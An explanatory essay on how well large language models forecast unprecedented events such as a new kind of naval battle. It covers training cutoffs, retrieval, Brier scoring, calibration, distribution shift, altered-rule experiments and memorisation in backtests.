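# How Reliable Are Language Models at Predicting Unprecedented Events Such as New Kinds of War?

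## What are we asking when we ask a language model to predict a new kind of battle?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text and then produces text of its own. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People can use them to forecast by typing in a question about the future and getting back a probability, usually with reasons. Military staffs have an interest in such forecasts, and *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) discusses wargames in which a model would simulate the adversary and predict the outcomes of actions. Forecasting a war that resembles earlier wars is already hard. It is harder when the weapons or methods have no precedent, because the text the model learned from contains no account of such a war.

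In an invented example, a country with hardly any warships closes a narrow strait to shipping, relying on thousands of cheap drones in the air and on the water. A larger navy announces that it will reopen the strait by force. We ask a language model whether, within 30 days of its first attempt, the navy will bring a convoy of at least ten merchant ships through with none sunk or disabled. The model gives a probability of 0.2 and adds four sensible paragraphs about minefields, air defense and the British and French failure at the Dardanelles in 1915.

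The question is worded carefully because nobody can grade the 0.2 forecast unless the question settles in advance what counts. The war over the Strait of Hormuz shows how people could otherwise disagree about the outcome. American forces have escorted merchant ships out of the Persian Gulf since July 2026, and in October the admiral in command declared the strait clear of Iranian mines. Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*, cite US officials as saying that Iranian drones and missiles then struck at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November, all of them trying to leave under American protection. A Pentagon spokesman called most of the information inaccurate. Someone who counts the ships that got out could say the navy has forced the strait, while someone who counts the ships that were hit could say it hasn't.

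### What the model has to go on

A developer trains a language model by having it predict, at each point in a text, which word or piece of a word comes next. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct piece slightly more probable. Further training on instructions and people's preferences makes the model able to answer questions. The developer then mostly leaves the parameters alone, because adding new material can damage what the model learned before (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025, *LLMLagBench*). Anything the model writes about the Dardanelles without looking it up comes from its stored knowledge, which is held in these parameters.

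The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text is supposed to contain nothing, and developers usually announce one. In practice, a model's knowledge does not end cleanly at that date. Pęzik and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events of 2021 to 2025 whose details nobody could have known beforehand, and looked for the dates at which each model's answers got abruptly worse. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the drop came in September 2023, although they give the company's declared cutoff as July 2024. They also asked the model for its cutoff and got September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, one in February 2023 and one in December 2024, which may reflect separate stages of training. Some of the decline in scores comes from refusals rather than missing knowledge, since developers train models to decline questions about recent events and a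 refusal also lowers the score.

Anthropic now publishes two cutoff dates for each Claude model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, its *Models overview* gives August 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and January 2026 as the limit of the training data. The cutoff can also vary with the subject. *Dated Data* (2024) traced models' knowledge of particular sources and found that it often ended far from the announced date, partly because collections of web pages contain much material older than the collection itself.

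Someone testing a model's forecasts has to check whether the model has stored anything from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a suggestive case in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. Newspapers had already discussed a November visit in October, so the model may have guessed. They advise leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. Pęzik and colleagues would add that the release date is a firm limit only for models whose parameters anyone can download, and is less reliable for models that run on the vendor's machines.

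The second source of information is retrieval, which means giving a model documents, such as news articles, to read when it answers. A notice that Anthropic placed in the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted on his blog, shows how retrieval differs from training. It describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. Those events came after the training cutoff, so the model has information about them "only from this notice". Reports of last week's drone sightings over the invented strait could likewise reach a model only through retrieval.

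Access to recent news can improve a language model's forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket at several dates during each event, with and without a searchable archive of news up to that date. On its error score, lower is better, and an even split over the possible answers gets 0.771. Without the archive, the models averaged about 0.77 both early and late in an event. Stored knowledge alone therefore helped most of them little on these questions, though the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.650 over the whole set. With the archive, the models improved as an event went on, averaging 0.670 over its opening third and 0.606 over its final third. But the study included only questions that the archive covered well, and a new kind of battle may not get good coverage, especially in its first week. News can also make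 forecasts less accurate. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), news snippets improved forecasts about finance and sports but worsened those about entertainment and technology.

### How new is the battle?

An event can happen after a model's training cutoff and still resemble events described in its training text. The cutoff date limits which events the model can have read about, while the training distribution is the range and frequency of situations represented in the text it learned from. An oil tanker seizure next month would fall after every existing model's cutoff, but the training text describes many earlier seizures that a model can use to make a forecast.

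*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters to distinguish degrees of novelty. The experimenters train a small model on puzzles about the string A P P L. They can then test it on the same string, on P A L P, which reorders the letters, or on A P P Y, which introduces a new letter. For battles we need four degrees of novelty, because a new weapon can also change what all the familiar elements do, and because a battle may never take place.

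The mildest form of novelty is a new instance of a familiar kind of event. If the navy had taken six convoys through the strait since spring, a question about the seventh would belong here, as does much conflict forecasting. Paleka and colleagues reprint a tally by ForecastBench's developers, whose benchmark is a widely used test of AI forecasters. In that tally, about half of the 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates, such as whether violence in a region will increase.

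The next case is a new combination of familiar elements, which roughly describes the invented question. Much has been written about convoys, narrow waters, mines and drones separately, but little about a navy fighting its way past a defense made up almost entirely of drones. The model has to combine what it learned about each element to predict a situation it has not seen.

Other battles are new because a weapon, doctrine or actor changes how causes work. Suppose the drones steer themselves and the defender can replace a day's losses overnight. Accounts of earlier convoys would still seem relevant, but many of the patterns in them would no longer hold. Jamming a drone's radio link would no longer send it astray, and surviving the first wave would no longer mean the worst was over. The wording of the question might not reveal these changes.

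Last, the question may be about a hypothetical battle that never happens. If the navy never sails, the 30 days never start and nobody can score the 0.2 forecast. This can be true of an otherwise ordinary battle, and it is normal in military planning, where a staff compares several operations and carries out one or none. A low forecast may even be why the navy does not sail.

These boundaries shift depending on when a model's training text ends. For a model whose text ends in January 2026, a months-long contest between escorted merchant ships and Iranian drones and missiles is at best a new combination. The war began on February 28. By November its record was long and still growing, and ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) could compare the number of reported attacks month by month. For a model trained on text from the end of 2026, the invented question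 would be much closer to a new instance.

No one can simply look up how far a question lies from a model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes how hard it is to say what lies outside the distribution of a model trained on so much text. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on simple children's-style stories that they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, then added mistakes to a chosen share of the words. Nobody has that control with a commercial model, so calling the strait question a "new combination" is a judgment, and a reasonable person could place it one step further from the training data.

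### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a chosen class of comparable cases, but choosing the class is difficult and can change the estimate. Suppose, using invented counts, that fleets have tried to pass a defended strait 20 times and succeeded 12 times, a rate of 0.6. Suppose also that only four convoys have ever sailed through drone attacks and one came through unharmed, a rate of 0.25. The first class includes sailing ships, which are a poor comparison for a convoy facing drones, and the second has too few cases to trust. Newer kinds of battle have fewer close precedents, which makes the choice harder.

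Once the outcome is in, the standard mark is the Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For several questions one takes the average. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens. For the strait:

| Forecast that the convoy gets through | Score if it does | Score if it does not |
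|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If the real chance is q and the forecast is p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which vanishes when p equals q. The second is the luck that remains even for a perfect forecaster. Differences between good systems tend to look small on this scale. In the tests in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), adding the best search method to a forecasting system moved its score on ForecastBench from 0.123 to 0.114. (Ye and colleagues used a version of the score for questions with several answers, so their figures cannot stand beside these.)

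Now suppose the convoy gets through. The model's forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64, which is poor, but it may still have been right, since it implies that one such convoy in five will succeed. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or exactly 1. The success is still evidence in favor of a rival forecaster who said 0.9, though not much to base a naval campaign on. The rival gave the success 4.5 times the probability that the model did, so someone who had trusted both equally should now put about 82% on the rival.

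We could learn much more from ten such battles. If the real chance of success were 0.2 each time, and the battles did not influence one another, eight or more successes would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of ten. But nobody has ten battles of a new kind, and ten from the same war would hardly be independent.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also takes many cases to measure. About a fifth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% should happen. A model may be well calibrated on elections and interest rates but badly calibrated on drone warfare, and testing it on elections will not reveal this. A well-calibrated forecast can also be useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five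 favorites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since a fifth of the cardinals given 10% won, but anyone would prefer that forecast. Its Brier score is also slightly better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

An average Brier score can hide skill at predicting rare events. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives only the base rate for the others averages 0.125. One who gives only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10. If the rare events are new kinds of war, the average ranks a forecaster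 with no skill at predicting them above one who predicts them perfectly.

The cleanest test is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they ask a model to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. Once November 2026 is over, for example, they could give a model the news up to the middle of November, ask whether attacks would hit ten or more escorted merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz by the end of the month, and mark the answer immediately. But a model trained on December's newspapers might answer 0.99 because it recalls the outcome, and the score would not distinguish this from foresight.

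The forecast of 0.2 therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the model has predictive skill on battles like this one, meaning that it predicts outcomes it could not have known more accurately than simple baselines such as the base rate. The second is how anyone could tell, since such battles are few and most of the imagined ones never happen.

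## Why can a model give a convincing but wrong account of something new?

The invented forecast for the strait came with four sensible paragraphs about minefields, air defense and the Dardanelles. Every sentence in them could be true and the probability could still be far off, because what makes an account of a battle read well has little to do with what decides the battle. The problem comes partly from how developers train models and what people have written about war, and partly from war itself, which makes forecasting hard for humans too.

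### Likely text and true text

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people wrote. On well-covered subjects, most of that text is right, so the model's answers tend to be right too. But nobody has written about the battle in the strait, because it hasn't happened. The model can only produce the kind of text that usually follows such a question, and no step in its training checks that text against a real battle. Later training on people's preferences doesn't solve this, since people rating an answer about the battle can judge only whether it sounds right.

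In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in tasks where the likelihood of the answer shouldn't matter. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely string of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, so a reader who couldn't decode the message would have no reason to doubt it.

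OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did better but followed the same pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both models are old now. Anyone can find a mistake in a decoded cipher by redoing the decoding, but nobody can check the forecast of a battle that way.

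Researchers who study hypothetical events have no outcome to compare a model's answer with, so they grade its reasoning. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six leading models 220 what-if questions from sources such as alternate-history forums. A grading model broke each answer into causal links and checked whether the answer supported each one. It also marked the answer against a list of points specific to the question. Even a perfect score would show only that an answer was coherent, not that it was correct. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 out of 100. Its score for causal links was 72.77 on science and technology but 57.38 on history, society and geopolitics, and about half of its weaker answers had a gap in the chain of causes.

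### What people write about war

People write a great deal about a few famous wars and very little about operations that failed quietly or never began. Suppose five of ten naval raids succeeded, and historians wrote nine pages about each success and one about each failure. Then 90% of the pages would describe successes, though half the raids failed. A model trained on those pages might overestimate how often such raids succeed. Having a tally of all ten raids in its training data could correct the error, but nobody has made such a tally for most kinds of battle.

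Much of this writing was also done with hindsight. An author who knows that a fleet turned back will include the warnings that proved right and leave out equally reasonable ones that didn't. A model trained on thousands of such accounts can write the same way about a battle that hasn't happened, with each cause leading neatly to the result, even though the facts known before a real battle usually fit several possible outcomes.

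The problem is extreme for nuclear war, since two nuclear-armed states have never fought one. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the public literature is heavily skewed towards threats, deterrence and signaling, with little written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use of nuclear weapons. They expect a model trained on this literature to produce arguments for escalation more readily than arguments for restraint. They base their view of the literature on the best-known authors in the field rather than on a count of any model's training text, but they are very likely right about it.

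### What nobody publishes

Some of the facts that decide a battle are not published. Suppose the escorts in the strait carry 400 interceptor missiles and fire two at each drone, so they can stop 200 drones. If the defender has 150 drones, the convoy probably gets through, and if the defender has 600, it probably doesn't. A language model can do this arithmetic correctly and write a convincing paragraph about either case, but only the defender knows how many drones it has.

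The defender also has reasons to mislead. It may exaggerate its stocks to deter an attack or understate them to lure the convoy in. Retrieval gives the model more recent reports, but these may not contain the true number, and many may agree only because they repeat the same false estimate. Even counts of past events can be disputed, as when American officials and a Pentagon spokesman disagreed about how many ships were hit off Hormuz. A sensible forecast accounts for the range of possible stocks, which makes the probability less extreme and the explanation less convincing.

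### The pull of precedent

The more a question resembles an earlier event, the more likely the model is to predict the same outcome. This usually helps, since a seventh convoy will probably fare much like the sixth, but it leads to errors when the right answer differs from the familiar pattern.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of real policies, some of them counterintuitive. In one famous experiment, daycare centers began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Models got this case right only 39% of the time. Accuracy did not detectably depend on how well known a result was, as measured by citations. Asking models to reason step by step greatly improved accuracy overall, but the benefit was 45% smaller (in log-odds) on counterintuitive cases. The paper attributes this to reasoning that often starts from the same wrong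 intuition, which later steps only partly correct.

Models may rely more heavily on precedents when the subject is war, because those precedents are few and vivid. For example, models asked about the war with Iran that began in February 2026 had a recent precedent in the fighting of June 2025.

### An opponent who can read the forecast

An enemy can react to a prediction. Suppose a navy must send a convoy through a strait with two equally good channels, and the convoy gets through only if the defender's drones are waiting in the other channel. A model predicts with probability 0.8 that the navy will take the northern channel, because navies usually have. The defender can ask the same model and send its drones north, but the navy can ask too and go south. In this simple game, neither side can do better than choosing at random, so the best forecast gives each channel a probability of 0.5, however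 much the forecaster has read.

Predictions of enemy behavior sometimes succeed because real commanders don't choose at random and one side often adapts slowly. But the enemy benefits most from a confident forecast based on its habits, because it can change them.

### When the situations change and when the causes change

The earlier section sorted battles by how new they are, but another distinction matters more for a forecaster's errors. If x is the description of a situation and y is its outcome, the training text reflects how often each situation arose, P(x), and how often each outcome followed it, P(y | x).

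Statisticians call a change in P(x) alone *covariate shift*. A navy might fight in narrow waters more often than before, while convoys fare as well there as they always did. A model trained on few accounts of narrow waters will be less accurate there, but the patterns it has learned still hold, and more such accounts would help. Statisticians call a change in P(y | x) *concept shift*, which means that the same situation now leads to different results. More accounts of old battles then only increase the model's confidence in a rate that no longer applies.

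Suppose attackers of a certain kind used to win 80% of the time, but defenders now have a new weapon that cuts that to 40%. The table gives the expected Brier score for each forecast.

| Forecast that the attacker wins | If attackers still win 80% | If attackers now win 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

A forecaster who still says 0.8 after the change has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.40. Someone who knows the new rate gets 0.24, and someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5 gets 0.25. Years of accurate study of the old battles have therefore produced much worse forecasts than always saying 0.5.

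But the left-hand column matters too, because armies and manufacturers announce revolutionary weapons far more often than revolutions occur. A forecaster who drops to 0.4 when nothing has changed scores 0.32 instead of 0.16. In this example, dropping to 0.4 beats staying at 0.8 only if the weapon has at least an even chance of working as advertised. A model that sticks to precedent will be right about most new weapons, so its record will look good until a new weapon does change how wars are fought.

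If battles were independent, evidence could correct the forecast fairly quickly. The attackers are three times as likely to lose under the new rate as under the old one (0.6 against 0.2). Someone who gave the weapon only a 5% chance of having this effect should raise that to about 59% after three defeats in a row. The first few forecasts are difficult because there are no defeats to count yet.

### What the mathematics guarantees

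Can a good record on old cases ever guarantee a good one on new cases? Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard answer in 2010, for yes-or-no predictions. For any prediction rule h chosen from a family H of possible rules,

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ.

The left side is the share of new cases that the rule gets wrong. The first term on the right is the share of old cases it gets wrong, which a backtest can estimate if the model hasn't already seen the outcomes.

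The term ½d measures how different the new situations look from the old ones. Any two rules in H disagree with each other on some fraction of the old situations and some fraction of the new ones. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. Estimating it requires descriptions of the situations but not their outcomes.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, on old cases plus new, that any single rule in H could achieve. It is small when one rule works well for both. Calculating it requires the outcomes of the new cases, which a forecaster doesn't have.

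Under covariate shift the bound can be useful. If the causes have stayed the same and a good rule exists, λ is small, and the forecaster can check how unusual the new situations look. Under concept shift it can be useless. In the invented example, the rule "the attacker wins" was wrong in 20% of old battles. If the new battles look just like the old ones on paper, ½d is zero. The best single rule for both periods is still "the attacker wins", with a total error of 0.2 + 0.6, so λ is 0.8. The three terms add up to 1, which means only that the rule will be wrong no more than 100% of the time. (It is in fact wrong 60% of the time.)

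The bound is still uninformative if the description mentions the weapon. A rule can now treat the new battles differently, so λ falls to 0.6. But ½d rises to 1, because two rules that differ only over the new weapon always agree on the old battles and always disagree on the new ones. The total is 1.8, which doesn't narrow the possible error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Given this bound, past accuracy on its own does not assure that a forecast about a new weapon will be good. The forecast may still be good, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and a model may do far better by reasoning about how the weapon works.

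### Experiments that change the rules

Researchers can create a small concept shift by altering one rule of a task that models do well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For example, they asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, to run Python programs in which lists start at 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 usually passed a separate, easier check that it understood the altered rule, but it still did substantially worse than on the ordinary task.

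Frequency seemed to affect accuracy here, as it had with the ciphers. Models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. Still, most results on the altered tasks were better than chance, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

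A model can keep using a familiar method after the problem has changed. When *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) redefined the order of operations so that addition comes before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20, a small model still multiplied first. Across a set of problems with altered premises, the accuracy of a model with seven billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Larger models also had trouble. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven leading models rarely adjusted their reasoning when researchers slightly changed well-known puzzles.

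In 2026, two papers on obscure programming languages gave very different results. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on languages such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and Shakespeare, in which a program reads like a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in the obscure languages, even with the documentation and up to five rounds of error messages. A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4, one of the models that had done badly in the first study, solved all 80 problems in three such languages and 79 in a fourth. This time it worked as a coding agent that could run programs and write programs that write other programs. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 65 problems in one language and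 six or fewer in each of the others.

So some of the models' apparent limits came from the test. The agent's success also depended on a computer that ran each program and immediately showed whether it worked.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these things more cleanly, using classical laws of science and altered versions of the same laws. The researchers warned the models that the familiar laws might not hold. In the easier task, the model sees both formulas and picks the one that holds. With no measurements, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 98.3% of the time when the familiar law held and 0% of the time when the altered one did. Nobody could have known which law held without measurements, so this wasn't a failure of logic, but the model guessed the familiar law nearly every time. With four measurements, it scored 100% on both. Someone forecasting a new war before its first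 battle is in the same position as the model with no measurements.

In the harder task, the model gets no formulas and has to work out its own. On altered classical laws, GPT-6 Astra's predictions were accurate 20% of the time with four preset measurements and 95% of the time with unlimited experiments. It recovered the exact law in only 1.7% of attempts. Strong models tended to fit the data with a flexible curve, which can predict well within the range tested but badly outside it.

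The same experiment shows how a convincing account can predict badly. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on altered versions of relations from recent papers, the grading model gave Terra's explanations an average of 0.815 out of 1, but Terra's numerical predictions scored only 0.060.

In those tests the models at least had the information that a law might have changed. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and gave them no task. One physical law was altered in 14 of the 15 rooms. In one room, for example, two balls rose into the air when they came close together. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. A discovery counted only if the model's report gave the law's exact conditions and supported them with experiments.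 Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a ball start moving by itself but continued with the tests it had planned. When the experimenters told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%.

The models also made the opposite mistake. In the one room with normal physics, the grading model rejected 36.1% of reports for inventing an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation of ordinary behavior. False alarms about the invented weapon would do harm too. Telling a model to expect more revolutions could help if it only missed them, but a model that also reports revolutions where there are none has to get better at distinguishing the two cases.

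### The argument from mathematical discovery

Recent results in mathematics are evidence that language models can do more than recite. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a set of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for decades, so the training text contained none for the model to recall. If a model can find such a proof, it may also be able to go beyond old patterns when it reasons about drones.

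Models have also become much better at learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that people could solve every game and no leading model scored above 1%. The score squares the ratio of human moves to the model's moves, so a model that needs ten times as many moves gets 1% rather than 10%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% by December with a special setup.

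Some of that rise came from changes to how the models were tested. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Some of the rise may also reflect practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Still, after the progress of 2026 it would be rash to say that models can't cope with new rules. To judge whether they could cope with a new kind of war, we need to know which conditions let them succeed in these games and whether a war provides any of them.

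A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and so can a computer if the proof is in a suitable form. A low success rate is tolerable because the check identifies the correct proofs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 95% of the time. The coding agent could also check its work by running its programs, and the ARC games showed the result of every move. There is no such check for 300 forecasts of the battle in the strait. If three of them are good, someone who picks one at random has a 1% chance of choosing a good one, and someone who picks the most persuasive may do no better.

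Everything needed to decide the mathematical conjecture also follows from the definitions, but a model can't infer the number of drones behind the coast from anything it can read. Networks don't change in response to a proof, and the rules of an ARC game stay fixed as the player learns them, but an enemy who sees that the navy has understood the drones will use them differently.

The ability that produced the proofs can therefore still help, though less. If a model is told that the drones steer themselves, it can work out that jamming their radio link will achieve little, even if every account it has read describes jamming as the answer. A model might do well on a war with no precedent if most of the outcome follows from known facts, such as a drone's range or the number of missiles a ship can carry. Better reasoning helps less when the outcome depends on secret stocks, morale or a commander's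 nerve.

Models could also help before the fighting starts by writing down several rival accounts of what the weapon will do. When Zhao and colleagues supplied the rival formulas in advance, GPT-6 Astra identified the right one after a single experiment in over 95% of cases drawn from recent papers. But the simulated measurements contained no noise, and the model chose its own experiments. A military staff has to learn from whatever battles occur, and luck may decide any of them. In the invented example, three defeats in a row were enough to make the new weapon's effect more likely than not. By then the attackers may have changed their methods, so the rate may no longer be 40%.

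## How much of a good score on past events is memory?

A backtest can't separate foresight from memory if the model's training data includes the outcomes. The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use only what was known before a certain date. If this worked, any past war could serve as a fair test.

### Telling a model to forget

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model might have read the answers. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff, so in principle no model could have read them. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

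A model that could forget on command should do about equally well on both groups of questions. Without the instruction, the models had an average Brier score of about 0.11 on the early questions and 0.24 on the late ones (lower is better). The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% on business questions, leaving a difference of 0.010, but 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would make famous wars among the worst subjects for this kind of test.

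Models trained to reason at length were worse at ignoring what they knew about later events. When instructed to ignore it, they still had a gap of 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models. Asking all the models to reason step by step raised the gaps to 0.097 and 0.067. Yet a grading model rated the reasoning models' explanations slightly better. It found no forbidden later facts in 98.8% of them, compared with 98.2% for the other models, and it found fewer logical errors.

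A tester can't rely on a model's explanation to show whether it remembered the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. It may have remembered that the war went on, but a careful person could have written the same thing in January 2023. Memory was easier to detect when Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023, because it cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that it was supposed to disregard.

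### Were the later questions just harder?

The gap between the early and late questions might have nothing to do with memory if the world became harder to predict. Li, Wang and colleagues checked this against people's forecasts on Metaculus, using only those made in the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored 0.232 on the early questions and 0.243 on the late ones, so the two groups were about equally hard for them.

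That comparison doesn't account for how far ahead the model has to forecast. A model that forgot everything after January 1, 2023 would be forecasting at most about 16 months ahead on the early questions, but at least two years ahead on the late ones. The people were forecasting from whenever each question opened. Some of the remaining gap could therefore persist even if the model forgot everything after that date.

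Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem, because the questions can't be harder for one model than for the other except through what each has read. On questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text runs to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff in September 2024, did worse, at 0.204. On questions that neither model could have read about, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 to 0.21, so its lead on the 2024 questions wasn't simply due to better forecasting. Relative to GPT-5.1, it did about 0.09 better on questions from the months that only it had trained on than on the others.

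Comparing one pair of models can show that difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, but not how large the effect is for models in general. Li, Wang and colleagues give neither a margin of error nor the number of questions in this comparison. The comparison also can't separate memory of an outcome from knowledge of the news just before it. A model trained on news up to December 15 can make a good guess about what will happen by December 31, even if its training text doesn't report the result. Either kind of knowledge spoils a backtest that is supposed to start in January 2023. More pairs with different cutoffs would help, because the advantage should move to a different period for each pair. The two models' individual scores fit this pattern, since each model got abruptly worse at its own cutoff.

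Li, Li and Cong (2026) looked for the same effect in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* and found little. They gave four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, without supplying news or telling the models to forget what they knew. The Claude models did slightly worse on the questions whose answers they could have read, scoring between 0.196 and 0.220 (lower is better) on those resolved by the end of 2024 and between 0.183 and 0.192 on those resolved from the end of June 2025.

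This is evidence that good scores on past events don't always come from memory. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, so its training text may cover many of the outcomes in the later group. Most of the questions also concern matters that few people write about afterwards. Only 34 of about 1,500 later questions are about geopolitics, while hundreds are about sports, cryptocurrency and the weather. Li, Li and Cong also sorted the questions by how much money people had bet on them. For every Claude model, the most heavily traded third was no harder than the least traded third before 2025, but was harder after June 2025. This is a sign of memory, since prominent events seem to be easier for a model when it may have read about them.

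Memory may not help much on some tasks. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) had GPT-4o read economic announcements with the dates removed and judge whether each would strengthen a currency. GPT-4o's training text ends two years later than GPT-3.5's, so if memory helped, its lead over GPT-3.5 should have been larger in those two years than before. Izadyar found no significant change. When asked to guess the year of an announcement from its figures, GPT-4o was right only 5.6% of the time. A description of a war, however, would usually make the year obvious.

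### Events that nobody could have foreseen

Memory matters most when the other available information is a poor guide to the outcome. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) told a model that the date was December 1, 2019, before the public had heard of Covid-19, and asked it to rank five American stocks by how well they would do over the next six months. On a scale where random ranking averages 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, the model scored 0.704. When it also had to check its reasoning for information from after that date and correct any it found, the score fell to 0.602. The same change barely affected its predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, which went from 0.815 to 0.813 on a different accuracy scale. Precedents and earlier opinions are a good guide to court decisions, so the model relied less on remembering the outcomes.

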